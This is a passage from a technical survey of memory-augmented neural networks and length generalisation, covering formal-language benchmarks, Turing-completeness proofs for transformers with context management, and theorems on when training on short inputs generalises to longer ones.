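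The stack probably helped more by simplifying what the controller had to learn than by adding storage. At 32 bits per number, the RNN's 256 hidden units hold 8,192 bits, far more than the 500 in the longest test string, but training did not produce an RNN that could use them for long strings. With a stack, the controller only has to learn when to push and when to pop, and both actions work the same way at any stack height.

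The tape's effect is harder to judge because the Tape-RNN had several advantages at once. One was that after reading a string, the controller could jump back to its beginning in a single action, without using a marker or measuring the distance. The five-state copying machine has to move back square by square until it finds its X. Delétang and colleagues built the jump in and do not report a Tape-RNN without it.

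In some versions, the Tape-RNN also received additional symbols after the input, up to twice the input's length, which gave it time to rearrange its tape before answering. The other architectures received no such symbols.

Later work suggests that jumps are not essential. Faria and Candido Junior simplified the Neural Turing Machine by removing search by content and making each head movement depend only on the current input. The simplified model's heads can move only one row at a time, yet it learned tasks including duplication and binary addition with perfect accuracy on longer inputs. It has separate heads for reading and writing, so the read head can stay at the start of the string while the write head moves on. But in these tests the network had access to its earlier output, unlike the Tape-RNN in the main comparison.

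Delétang and colleagues also set the memory size by hand. The tape had 256 cells and the stack 128 during training, and they enlarged both for longer test strings. This did not affect the controller's choices, because the controller reads only the current cell or the top of the stack. But the scores don't measure how well a network would manage a memory that was too small.

### Best runs and average runs

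Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the right algorithm at all. Reporting the best run favours architectures with more runs. The Tape-RNN had 180 runs per task, counting all its settings, and the transformer had 150, while the RNN, the LSTM and the Stack-RNN had 30 each.

The Tape-RNN does worse when scores are averaged over random starts. Its score on Binary Addition drops from 100% to 74.3%, and the number of tasks on which it reaches 90% falls from 11 to 6. The Stack-RNN goes from 7 to 6, so the two are level by this measure. The Tape-RNN still has much higher averages on duplication and addition, and the plain RNN gets no higher than 50% on either. The tape therefore made it possible to learn a general procedure, but individual runs often failed to find it.

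### A task on the wrong level

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas the 15 tasks require the network to produce an output. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) objected that such experiments concern a hierarchy of functions, which researchers understand less well.

In Missing Duplicate, one of the tasks, the input is a binary string written twice with one symbol hidden, and the network must supply that symbol. A finite automaton with two states can do this by tracking whether the number of visible 1s is odd or even. A string written twice contains an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 if the visible count is odd and 0 if it is even. Delétang and colleagues placed the task on the tape level because checking whether a string consists of two identical halves requires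 that much memory, but supplying the hidden symbol doesn't require this check.

The RNN learned Parity Check perfectly but scored only 52.3% on Missing Duplicate, which it could have solved with almost the same rule, so lack of memory cannot explain the failure. The shortcut might also explain why a more elaborate stack network solved Missing Duplicate perfectly even after Delétang and colleagues cut its stack to a single cell. They suspected that the network had packed several values into the cell.

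Butoi and colleagues trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 formal languages. None of them generalised perfectly except on languages that a finite automaton can recognise and on one that requires counting. The transformer again did worse than the recurrent networks. The study included no networks with a stack or tape, so it supports the ranking of these three architectures but does not test whether external memory helps.

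### Positions the transformer had never seen

A transformer already keeps a record of every input symbol, so lack of memory probably isn't why it fails to reverse a string. Delétang and colleagues suspected the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each symbol's position. Beyond length 40, these take values that never occurred in training. The activations in the network's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150.

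Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested this explanation on the same tasks and lengths. They labelled the symbols' positions with random numbers between 1 and 2,048, in ascending order, instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A string of five symbols might have the positions 12, 340, 377, 1,502 and 1,931. The network can still learn which symbol comes first, and its training includes position numbers from the whole range it will need for 500 symbols.

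| Task | Best transformer, ordinary positions | Best transformer, random positions | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse String | 62.3 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Duplicate String | 52.8 | 75.1 | 100 |
| Odds First (odd-numbered symbols, then even) | 52.8 | 69.3 | 100 |
| Binary Addition | 54.3 | 64.5 | 100 |
| Parity Check | 51.9 | 52.6 | 100 |

Most of the gap on reversal disappeared without any change to the memory. But the method requires the designer to know the maximum test length in advance in order to choose a large enough range of numbers.

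The transformer's scores also depended on how it produced its answer. When Delétang and colleagues let it see the symbols it had already written before choosing the next one, its best score rose to 100% on duplication and 69.0% on addition, but fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on Bucket Sort. The recurrent networks' scores hardly changed.

Parity Check did not benefit from random positions, so something else must be wrong there. An analysis of a related task, Cycle Navigation, suggests a possible cause. In that task, the network follows steps around a ring of five places and must output the final position. The transformer spread its attention evenly over the string, which gave it the proportion of each kind of step instead of the number. One more step changes a proportion by 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols but by only 1/500 in a string of 500, so the five possible answers become harder to tell apart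 as strings get longer.

### Later scores on the benchmark

Adding a stack can help transformers as well. In *StackTrans*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed stacks between a transformer's layers and compared it with an ordinary transformer on 12 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on Parity Check and from 55% to 100% on reversal, but stayed at 48% on Binary Addition. To train on all symbols in parallel, they passed the stack from layer to layer at each symbol, rather than from one symbol to the next. A stack that receives only a few items cannot hold a long string, so the network probably does not reverse strings the way the Stack-RNN does, by pushing and popping their symbols.

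Scores from different studies are hard to compare. The Stack-RNN that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 80% on reversal, compared with a best score of 100% in 2022. *DeltaProduct* (2025) and *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025), which present newer recurrent designs, use test strings of 40 to 256 symbols instead of 41 to 500. For its own networks, *DeltaProduct* reports the best of three runs, while *Structured Linear CDEs* reports the average of five.

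Some of the tasks are difficult for small transformers even at the training length. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, trained four-layer transformers with several positional encodings on all 15 tasks, using strings of 256 symbols. At that length, every version scored at chance on both kinds of modular arithmetic and on solving equations, and none produced a completely correct answer in multiplication or square roots. Low scores on longer strings in these tasks are therefore not evidence of a problem specific to length.

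### Why the 2022 scores do not describe present language models

The transformer scores from 2022 come from networks with five layers and 64 numbers per symbol, which Delétang and colleagues trained from scratch on one task at a time. In the main comparison, these networks had to answer without writing any intermediate steps. The scores therefore do not describe present language models, which are far larger, have learned from a huge range of text and can work through a problem in writing before they answer.

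In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a test of 115 tasks for large language models, including 20 at the Turing machine level, which the earlier benchmark left out. They stated the tasks in ordinary language and checked the written steps, such as each change to a stack, as well as the answer. The models did worse at the higher levels, but their results improved steadily with more computation, and Dong and colleagues found no absolute limit. They attribute the remaining errors to inefficiency, and estimate that making the models reliable in this way would take an impractical amount of computation, although ordinary programs need little for the same tasks.

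## Is a language model with external memory a Turing machine?

A language model can be the controller of a Turing machine if the software around it stores text that can grow without limit and shows the model the right part of that text at each step. A deployed model can't do this alone because its numerical precision and its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one step, are both fixed. Several well-known proofs that transformers are Turing-complete leave out one or both of these limits. What a real system can compute depends largely on its context management, the rule that decides which stored text enters the window.

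### Generated text as a tape

A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, and reads the longer text to produce the next. Researchers call the working it writes out before an answer a chain of thought. Unlike a Turing machine, the model can't overwrite what it has written. But a full record of a machine's steps contains the same information as its tape, because the symbol on any square is the last one the machine wrote there.

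The proof in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* uses this fact to build a transformer that simulates any given Turing machine. Each output records the machine's state and the symbol it is scanning. The "State" and "Reads" columns below show the first seven outputs when the five-state copying machine described earlier runs on the string 01. The network computes the other columns from those two.

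| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick | 0 | X | right | 1 |
| 2 | carry 0 | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 3 | carry 0 | # | # | right | 3 |
| 4 | carry 0 | blank | 0 | left | 4 |
| 5 | return 0 | # | # | left | 3 |
| 6 | return 0 | 1 | 1 | left | 2 |
| 7 | return 0 | X | 0 | right | 1 |

To produce the seventh output, the network has to find out which symbol is on the square the head has just reached. It does so in three layers:

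1. The first layer applies the machine's table of rules to every earlier output, which gives the symbol written and the direction of the move.
2. The second layer averages the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The six moves here average 0, so the head is back on square 1.
3. The third layer looks for the latest earlier step at which the head was on that square. This was step 1, when the machine wrote X, so the scanned symbol is X.

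The averaging and the search both use attention, which scores all earlier positions and combines their contents. Other parts of the transformer copy in the input at the start and supply a blank for any square the head has not visited. For a machine with q states and s symbols, the network needs only one layer for the input, three for the output, and 2q + 4s + 11 numbers per position. The copying machine, counting halting as a sixth state, needs 43 numbers per position.

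The proof makes three assumptions that deployed models do not meet:

- **Unlimited precision.** After a million steps, a difference of one square changes the average move by only a millionth, so the network needs more digits the longer it runs.
- **An unlimited window.** The network must be able to look back at every step, which means about two million steps when the copying machine copies 1,000 symbols.
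- **Hard attention.** The search puts all its weight on the best match, whereas the softmax in ordinary transformers always gives some weight to the rest.

The proof fails at fixed precision. Without position numbers, its transformer responds only to the proportion of each symbol in the input, so it can't tell ab from aabb or check whether the number of a's is even. At fixed precision, the position numbers can take only finitely many values, so adding them is equivalent to using a larger alphabet, and the same limitation applies.

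### One system or a growing family

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, argue that most published proofs of this kind need a different model for longer inputs, because they let the window or the precision grow with the input. Turing-completeness requires a single system to compute a given function at every input length. The paper describes a deployed system as three fixed parts: a transformer with a set window and precision, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager.

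Cui and colleagues compare this to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so researchers study families with a separate circuit for each input length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine can decide a problem in T(n) steps on inputs of length n, circuits with on the order of T(n)² gates can decide it too. This does not make any single circuit universal. A family of circuits can even decide problems that no Turing machine can, because there may be no program that constructs the circuit for each length.

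The comparison fits the 2019 proof less well, because that proof uses the same weights for inputs of every length. Even so, an unlimited window is different from a Turing machine's unlimited tape. A longer tape leaves the machine's controller unchanged, but a longer window changes the controller as well as the memory, because the transformer in the proof takes in its whole history at every step and needs increasingly precise numbers to do so.

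The proofs remain useful as resource bounds, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. They give a window and a precision sufficient for an input of a given length. With one token per step, for example, a window of a million tokens has room for the copying machine's steps on a string of roughly 700 symbols. Later proofs have lowered these requirements. In William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's construction, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input length plus the number of steps. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang's construction needs a constant number of bits and a window only as long as the tape. For 1,000 symbols, that window would be about 2,000 tokens instead of two million.

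### How context management sets the limit

With the transformer's window and precision fixed, Cui and colleagues compare what different context managers allow it to compute:

| Context management | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Replace old text with a summary | At most a finite automaton |
| Read from the front of the text, append one token to the end | A Turing machine with tape proportional to the input |
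| The same, but sometimes append two tokens | A Turing machine |
| Read and write an external memory | A Turing machine |

When the text fills the window, the manager has the model summarize it and replaces the text with the summary. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that does this. Input still outside the window enters later, in order, and everything the system retains about earlier input has to fit in the window. A window of N tokens can have only finitely many different contents, so the system is a finite automaton.

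That limit may be very distant, since a window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 1.6 million bits. Poor summaries are likely to cause trouble much sooner. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of how AI agents store information, describes "summarization drift", in which each round of compression loses rare details. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week and three rounds of summaries, the instruction may be gone. Du does not measure how often this happens, but says it resembles problems people have reported with deployed systems. Du recommends keeping the original records in an external store. The finite-automaton limit does not apply to coding agents that can also save and reread files, provided the storage can grow.

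When the model's output is one token per step, the manager can treat the text as a queue. The model reads the first few tokens, and the manager adds the model's output to the end and deletes the first token. The text never gets longer, so an ordinary Turing machine can simulate the system with a tape whose length is proportional to the input's.

The converse also holds, even with a window of two tokens. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, show how the model can move a marker that represents the head. Suppose the text is A B C\* D, with the marker on C:

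| The model reads | It appends | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A B | A | B C\* D A |
| B C\* | B\* | C\* D A B\* |
| C\* D | C | D A B\* C |

The text has rotated, and the marker has moved one place left, from C to B. Moving it right is much harder, because the model rewrites each symbol using only that symbol and the one to its right. Information can travel only leftwards, so the model has to send signals around the whole ring many times to work out the marker's new position. In a text of n symbols, a move to the left takes n − 1 steps, while a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 1,000 symbols, that is 999 steps for a left move and almost a billion for a right move. Cui and colleagues complete the argument by proving that a transformer with a two-token window can carry out any rule that turns two symbols into one.

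Unlike this queue, the sliding window in many chat systems keeps only the latest turns and permanently drops the rest, so such a system is again a finite automaton.

If the model can sometimes append two tokens while the manager deletes one, the text can grow as the computation requires. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine. In a later version of their universal system, only 14 of the 1,857 rules produce two symbols.

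### A universal machine in 29 prompts

An external memory that the system can read and write directly avoids this slow rotation. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) adds one to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without changing the model's weights. The memory is a dictionary, which stores a value under each name. It holds the tape and head position of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, along with a prompt for each state.

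The system repeats the same cycle for every step of the machine:

1. A short program fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes out the actions to take.
3. The program finds these actions in the model's output and carries them out, by writing a symbol, moving the head and selecting the next prompt.

In state A, for example, the universal machine leaves the scanned symbol unchanged and moves right. It then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt gives the actions for 0 first, then a condition that replaces them if the symbol is 1. The model only has to determine whether the condition is true and repeat the correct actions. Every prompt begins with the same set of worked examples.

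Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state takes the same actions for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans proved by induction that if the model answers all 29 correctly, the system reproduces the universal machine's run step by step, however long the run is. He ran the model on each prompt, and all 29 answers were correct.

The finite test covers runs of every length because the prompts never get longer. The head's position and the rest of the tape stay outside the model, so every step uses one of the same 29 prompts. This depends on the model always giving the same answer to the same prompt, so Schuurmans used greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token. If a fault still changed one answer in a million, most runs of several million steps would go wrong.

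The prompts also needed careful design. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle conditions that included an "else". Schuurmans could not get it to run a smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, without adding states, because each state required three conditions. The test therefore showed only that this model could follow these 29 prompts, not programs in general.

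### How much of the work the model does

Schuurmans restricted the program around the model to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that the program would not be universal by itself. Schuurmans and colleagues still considered it a weakness of the 2023 result, because it did some of the computation. They replaced it with software that only moved the window and appended the model's output. With a single prompt, they made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of a universal queue system correctly under greedy decoding.

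In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which Llama 4 followed all of them. They used an automated trial-and-error search that revised the prompt based on the rules the model had got wrong.

Lewandowski and colleagues then replaced Llama 4 with untrained networks that had random weights. Instead of writing a prompt, they trained two small networks to translate the symbols of the queue system into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, the random networks also carried out all 1,857 rules. They conclude that training makes it easier to get language models to do a particular computation, but does not give them their universality.

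The result also shows that universality requires little of the model. The model only has to reproduce a finite table, so a lookup table with 1,857 entries would be just as universal in the same loop.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. They therefore allow only simple managers in their comparison, which can store text in structures such as queues and perform fixed operations on it. Many current agents can run programs, so we learn nothing about their language models from knowing that the agents are Turing-complete. The agents' performance in practice depends on whether the model writes the right program and uses its result correctly.

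### Fetching the tape by address

*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes a more explicit way to simulate a Turing machine with a small window. The method divides the tape into blocks of B tokens, each with an address. If a block holds 64 squares, the 2,001 squares that the copying machine needs for 1,000 symbols take up 32 blocks. At each step, the system fetches the block under the head, applies the machine's rule and writes the block back. The system also fetches the next block when the head crosses a boundary.

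Attention compares the tokens in the window with one another, so the computation per step is proportional to B², and a run of T steps takes on the order of T · B² operations. Since B is fixed, the computation per step does not increase as the tape gets longer.

The construction assumes that the system can fetch a block by its exact address in a fixed number of queries. An ordinary indexed store can do this, but many agents instead search their memory for the text most similar to a query, which Chen and Liu note is a different kind of retrieval. Similarity search would not work for a tape with several identical blocks, such as long runs of 0s, for the same reason that a Neural Turing Machine can't find a repeated symbol by its content alone.

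A fixed window also limits the length of an address, but this hardly matters in practice, since 20 decimal digits can label 10^20 blocks, and a system could avoid long addresses by requesting the next or previous block. Chen and Liu present their universality theorem as a restatement of earlier results. Their own work is mainly about choosing which blocks to keep in the window, and they tested it on artificial sequences of memory requests, without a language model.

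Trained networks can have trouble computing addresses. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small language models to read one block of external memory at a time and output a pointer to the next. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of disks between three pegs, one model solved an average of 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most failures came from arithmetic on numbers or tokens absent from the training data. A version with a stack, which needs no pointers, solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, which take up to 1,048,575 moves.

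### Arithmetic of unlimited length

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed transformer with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if its context window is unlimited and it writes out its working. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, so the network would have to tell every length apart.

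Rounding eventually makes this impossible. The network marks positions with values calculated from sines and cosines, and at finite precision these values start to repeat. Attention weights can also become too small to store. If the network spreads its attention evenly over 100,000 symbols, each gets a weight of 0.00001, which rounds to 0 at four decimal places.

Unlimited precision removes the rounding but not the dilution of attention. Qiao and colleagues show that in a transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the final output by at most

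C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the network. With two layers, (ln n)/n falls from about 0.007 for 1,000 tokens to 0.000014 for a million. Yet changing one digit of a sum changes the answer. It follows that no fixed transformer can give the right answer at every length and always prefer the correct token by some fixed margin. The 2019 proof escapes this bound because hard attention can put all its weight on a single token.

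Greedy decoding needs no fixed margin, since even a tiny lead is enough. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove the weaker result that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a network that is correct at every length. One condition is that the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution, which is an idealisation because computers store weights in a finite number of bits. Another limits how many ways the network may write out its working. The theorem does not give the expression length at which such a network would fail.

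Qiao and colleagues propose an agent with a memory and two finite-precision transformers. One transformer decides whether to continue, and the other carries out the next step. Simple tools pass text between the transformers and the memory, and each cycle reproduces one step of a Turing machine. The size and precision of the transformers depend on the machine's table of rules but not on the length of the input, and the same tools work for every machine. Qiao and colleagues construct the weights by hand, and they show that a single transformer could do both jobs with a suitable prompt.

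They also tested the idea with existing language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, with written reasoning but no tools. In the other, it worked as an agent. It chose an operator, a tool extracted that operator and the numbers on either side, the model calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and did not choose the order of operations.

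At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better than the single response, or worse. Qiao and colleagues analysed the errors of GLM-4.5-Air in detail:

| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Output cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

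Of the agent's mathematical errors, 60 came from doing operations in the wrong order and 66 from the calculations themselves. The experiment supports working in small steps as a practical method, but the agent also called the model many more times, and 30 operators are too few to test a claim about unlimited length. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better with either method.

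The theorem assumes that every call is correct, but these models made errors. An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls, one to choose each operator and one to apply it. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being right, the agent would solve only about 55% of such expressions. To solve 99% of them, it could make no more than about one error in 6,000 calls.

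## When does correct behaviour on short inputs guarantee it on long ones?

Correct behaviour on short inputs guarantees it on long ones only if something besides the examples excludes every rule that fits the short inputs but fails on long ones. Some theorems assume a limit on the information the learner can use, and others assume a preference for simple rules. Nobody has shown that an ordinary trained network satisfies all the assumptions of any of these theorems.

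### A rule that changes after 40 symbols

Suppose a network correctly reverses every binary string of up to 40 symbols. It may be following a rule that reverses every string, or one that reverses strings of up to 40 symbols and copies longer ones. No test on strings of up to 40 symbols can distinguish these rules. Testing up to 400 symbols would expose the second rule, but not one that starts copying at 401. Every finite set of examples is consistent with some incorrect rule of this kind. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with "quus", an invented operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

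A network can handle short inputs correctly and fail on longer ones without containing any explicit condition about length. If it stores each symbol under its position number, training on strings of up to 40 symbols teaches it what to do with positions 1 to 40 but doesn't determine how it responds to position 41. Yuhang He and Si Wu report a transformer of this kind in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. It reversed strings of 40 symbols without error, but by 50 symbols it did no better than chance.

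### Positions and matches

He and Wu explain such failures by what a learner reads when it chooses an action. They use the term "situation" for everything the choice depends on. A situation can include coordinates, such as a position, a count or a time, which keep taking new values as inputs get longer. It can also include coincidences, meaning whether two things match, which have the same two possible values at every length. The number of repetitions, which the Neural Turing Machine failed to track, was a coordinate.

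A learner can reverse a string using a counter whose value it never reads. For each symbol it receives, it moves the counter forward one step and records the symbol at the new value. To answer, it repeatedly retrieves the symbol most recently recorded at the counter's current value, outputs it and moves the counter back one step. For the string abc, it records a at 1, b at 2 and c at 3, then retrieves c, b and a. The counter's value grows with the string's length, but the learner's choices depend only on whether it is receiving or answering, which symbol it receives and which symbol it retrieves.

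The first part of He and Wu's main theorem makes the twin argument precise. Suppose a learner reads a coordinate while answering and is correct on every input of up to N symbols. Some longer input will give the coordinate a value that never occurred on the shorter ones. If we change only the learner's answer for that value, it behaves the same on all inputs of up to N symbols but answers the longer one incorrectly. This assumes that the altered version is among the rules the learner could have acquired, which He and Wu think is true of large networks. The theorem shows that the examples don't determine which rule the learner acquires, but it doesn't show that training will find the wrong one.

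The second part of the theorem covers learners that read only matches, symbols and a finite internal state. With S possible situations and A possible actions, such a learner can follow at most A^S rules. Eight situations and ten actions allow at most 100 million. Every incorrect rule fails on some input of finite length. Because there are finitely many incorrect rules, there is a length L such that each of them fails on some input no longer than L. A learner that is correct on all inputs up to length L is therefore correct on every input its memory can hold.

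### Why two symbols can be enough for reversal

The input length by which every incorrect rule has failed may be enormous. He and Wu therefore define a much smaller length, N*, for each correct procedure. Every situation that can ever arise when the procedure runs already arises on inputs of length N* or less.

For reversal, N* is 2. Strings of one or two binary symbols include both symbols as inputs, both symbols as retrieved values, and the switch from receiving to answering. They produce eight situations, which longer strings only repeat. Binary addition has 67 situations, which depend on the two current digits, the carry and whether either number has ended. All 67 occur by length 9, which allows eight digits and a plus sign. To measure these lengths, He and Wu ran hand-written procedures on random inputs of up to 60 symbols and recorded when new situations stopped appearing.

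If a learner takes the same actions as the correct procedure on every input up to length N*, it will also do so on longer inputs that fit in its memory. Each step leads to a situation it has already handled correctly, so it takes the correct next step. For this to hold, both its answers and its memory operations must match those of the correct procedure. A learner that produces the right answers by holding short strings in its internal state has not shown that it can use its external memory correctly.

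A controller with spare internal states can behave correctly on short inputs and still fail on longer ones. He and Wu prove that if a correct procedure needs k states, a controller with (m + 2)k states can follow it on all inputs of up to m symbols and then fail at m + 1, using the extra states to count the symbols. For example, if the procedure needs two states and the controller has 100, it can be correct on all inputs of up to 48 symbols and wrong at 49.

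This greatly weakens the guarantee for neural networks. He and Wu's trained controller has 256 hidden units, which at 32 bits each could have up to 2^8,192 joint states, so the theorem gives no practical training length for it.

### The range of the memory

He and Wu built a memory from cyclic counters, which they call clocks. A clock with rings of 5 and 8 positions moves both rings together and returns to its starting point after 40 steps, because 5 and 8 share no factor. The number of distinct readings, L, is the product of the ring sizes. Larger rings extend the memory without changing the controller, because the controller never receives the readings.

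If the machine never has to compare readings L or more steps apart, it behaves exactly as it would with unlimited clocks. Beyond this range, two moments can have the same reading, and the machine may retrieve the wrong record. For reversing random bits, He and Wu predict an accuracy of

(L + (n − L)/2) / n

on strings of n symbols, where n is greater than L. With L = 40 and n = 100, the last 40 symbols are still available, so the first 40 answers are correct. Each of the other 60 answers retrieves a later symbol that has the same reading as the one required. Random bits match half the time, so about 30 of these answers are correct too, and the expected accuracy is (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70.

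### A controller trained on five symbols

He and Wu built the clocks, the exact search and the list of permitted moves by hand. Training only had to produce a controller that moved the clocks, chose what to record and turned the retrieved records into answers. During training, they blurred the clocks so that gradient descent could work, then gradually sharpened them into exact ones.

They trained this machine on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, using strings of up to 40 symbols and three runs per task. Thirty of the 45 runs learned the training lengths, and 27 of those scored at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. Among the LSTM and transformer runs that learned the training lengths, 12 of 19 LSTM runs and none of the 19 transformer runs reached that score. He and Wu allowed their machine up to six attempts per run and the other networks up to three. Their machine solved five tasks that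 neither the LSTMs nor the transformers solved, including duplication and binary addition, although the best Tape-RNN runs had already solved all five in 2022.

He and Wu then shortened the training strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answer symbols on lengths 41 to 500, from the worst of the three runs to the best.

| Task | N* | Trained up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
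| Reversal | 2 | 50.7 to 98.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplication | 3 | 50.1 to 51.7 | 55.7 to 100 | 100 | 98.6 to 100 |
| Binary addition | 9 | 25.6 to 37.2 | 44.1 to 48.8 | 72.2 to 83.2 | 97.5 to 99.1 |
| Modular arithmetic | 15 | 19.7 to 19.9 | 20.0 to 20.5 | 67.3 to 71.5 | 99.8 to 100 |

All three reversal machines needed training only on binary strings of one to five symbols, of which there are just 62. After He and Wu gave them clocks with 1,062,347 readings, each machine reversed a random string of a million symbols without error. This worked because the hand-built memory presented the controller with the same few situations at every length.

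Reaching N* was often not enough, however. None of the reversal machines trained on up to three symbols generalised perfectly, even though N* for reversal is 2. The addition machines trained on up to ten symbols were correct on short sums but got none of 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers completely right. Machines trained on sums of up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of the same long sums right.

He and Wu also looked for signs of such failures on short inputs. They retrained some machines with an extra input that counted the steps, then shifted this count to values it would normally reach only on much longer strings. The shift changed none of the reversal machines' answers, and these machines were perfect at length 500. On modular arithmetic, it changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 was only 29% to 67%. The test was less informative for addition, where one machine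 changed 20% of its answers but still scored 95.3% at length 500. The test also requires knowing which coordinate a network might be reading and being able to shift it.

### What chain of thought can learn to continue

A language model that writes out its working can in principle simulate any Turing machine if its context window and precision are large enough. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which of these simulations a transformer could learn from short examples and continue correctly at greater lengths.

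Their analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing computations that transformers can perform. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition, and then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. For example, a single program can recognise balanced brackets nested at most four deep in strings of any length. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones always stays between 0 and 4 and is 0 at the end.

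*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner will generalise in length on any task that C-RASP can express. This learner has the following properties:

- It sees every input up to some length and fits all of them perfectly.
- It chooses among finite-precision transformers in which the interaction between two positions depends only on how far apart they are, and disappears beyond some distance.
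- It prefers simpler transformers to more complex ones.

As the training length increases, the learner eventually settles on a transformer that keeps working at greater lengths, but the theorem does not give the training length at which this happens. Kraus and colleagues report that C-RASP has also predicted the results of ordinary training well, in that transformers tend to generalise on tasks it can express and fail on those it can't.

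### The limit set by counting

Kraus and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs with a chain of thought can decide only problems in the class TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, and whose gates can test whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s is in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that evaluating arbitrarily nested formulas of "and", "or" and "not" is outside TC⁰, and so is tracking five objects through a long series of swaps.

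The proof depends on how little information a C-RASP program takes from its input. Apart from a few symbols near the end, the program uses only a fixed number of counts. If it uses ten counts on a binary input of 1,000 symbols, there are at most 1,001^10, or about 10^30, combinations of values. There are about 10^301 possible inputs, so many must produce the same counts. If two inputs have the same counts and the same symbols near the end, the program will write the same chain of thought for both, however long it is. A TC⁰ circuit can calculate the counts and look up the final answer in a table whose size grows polynomially with input length.

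Earlier theorems showed that a transformer can solve problems outside TC⁰ by writing out its working. But Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a finite alphabet and standard ways of marking positions, the idealised learner does not reliably generalise to longer inputs on these problems. If the test length grows fast enough relative to the training length, the learner will keep failing at some training lengths, however far training continues. The theorem does not show that it will fail at, say, twice the training length.

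### Signposts and recorded changes

The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several records about the same tape square. The transformer in the 2019 proof does the second at every step. Kraus and colleagues found a form of written working that avoids both.

First, each tape square gets a unique marker, called a signpost. The model only checks whether two signposts match, or selects the next or previous one, so it doesn't need the meaning of any particular signpost. This resembles He and Wu's counter, where the controller uses matches without reading the position itself.

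Second, the model records changes to a square instead of its contents. For each symbol, it can then calculate a balance: 1 if the square originally held that symbol, plus the number of changes to it, minus the number of changes from it. The current symbol has a balance of 1, and all the others have a balance of 0. When the five-state copying machine described earlier copies the string 01, the first square goes through these changes:

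| Record for square 1 | Balance of 0 | Balance of X | Current symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 changes to X | 0 | 1 | X |
| X changes to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation does not depend on the order of the changes, so the model only has to count them. It can then apply the machine's table of rules to the current state and symbol. Each step takes four tokens, so copying 1,000 symbols would take about eight million tokens, plus the final answer.

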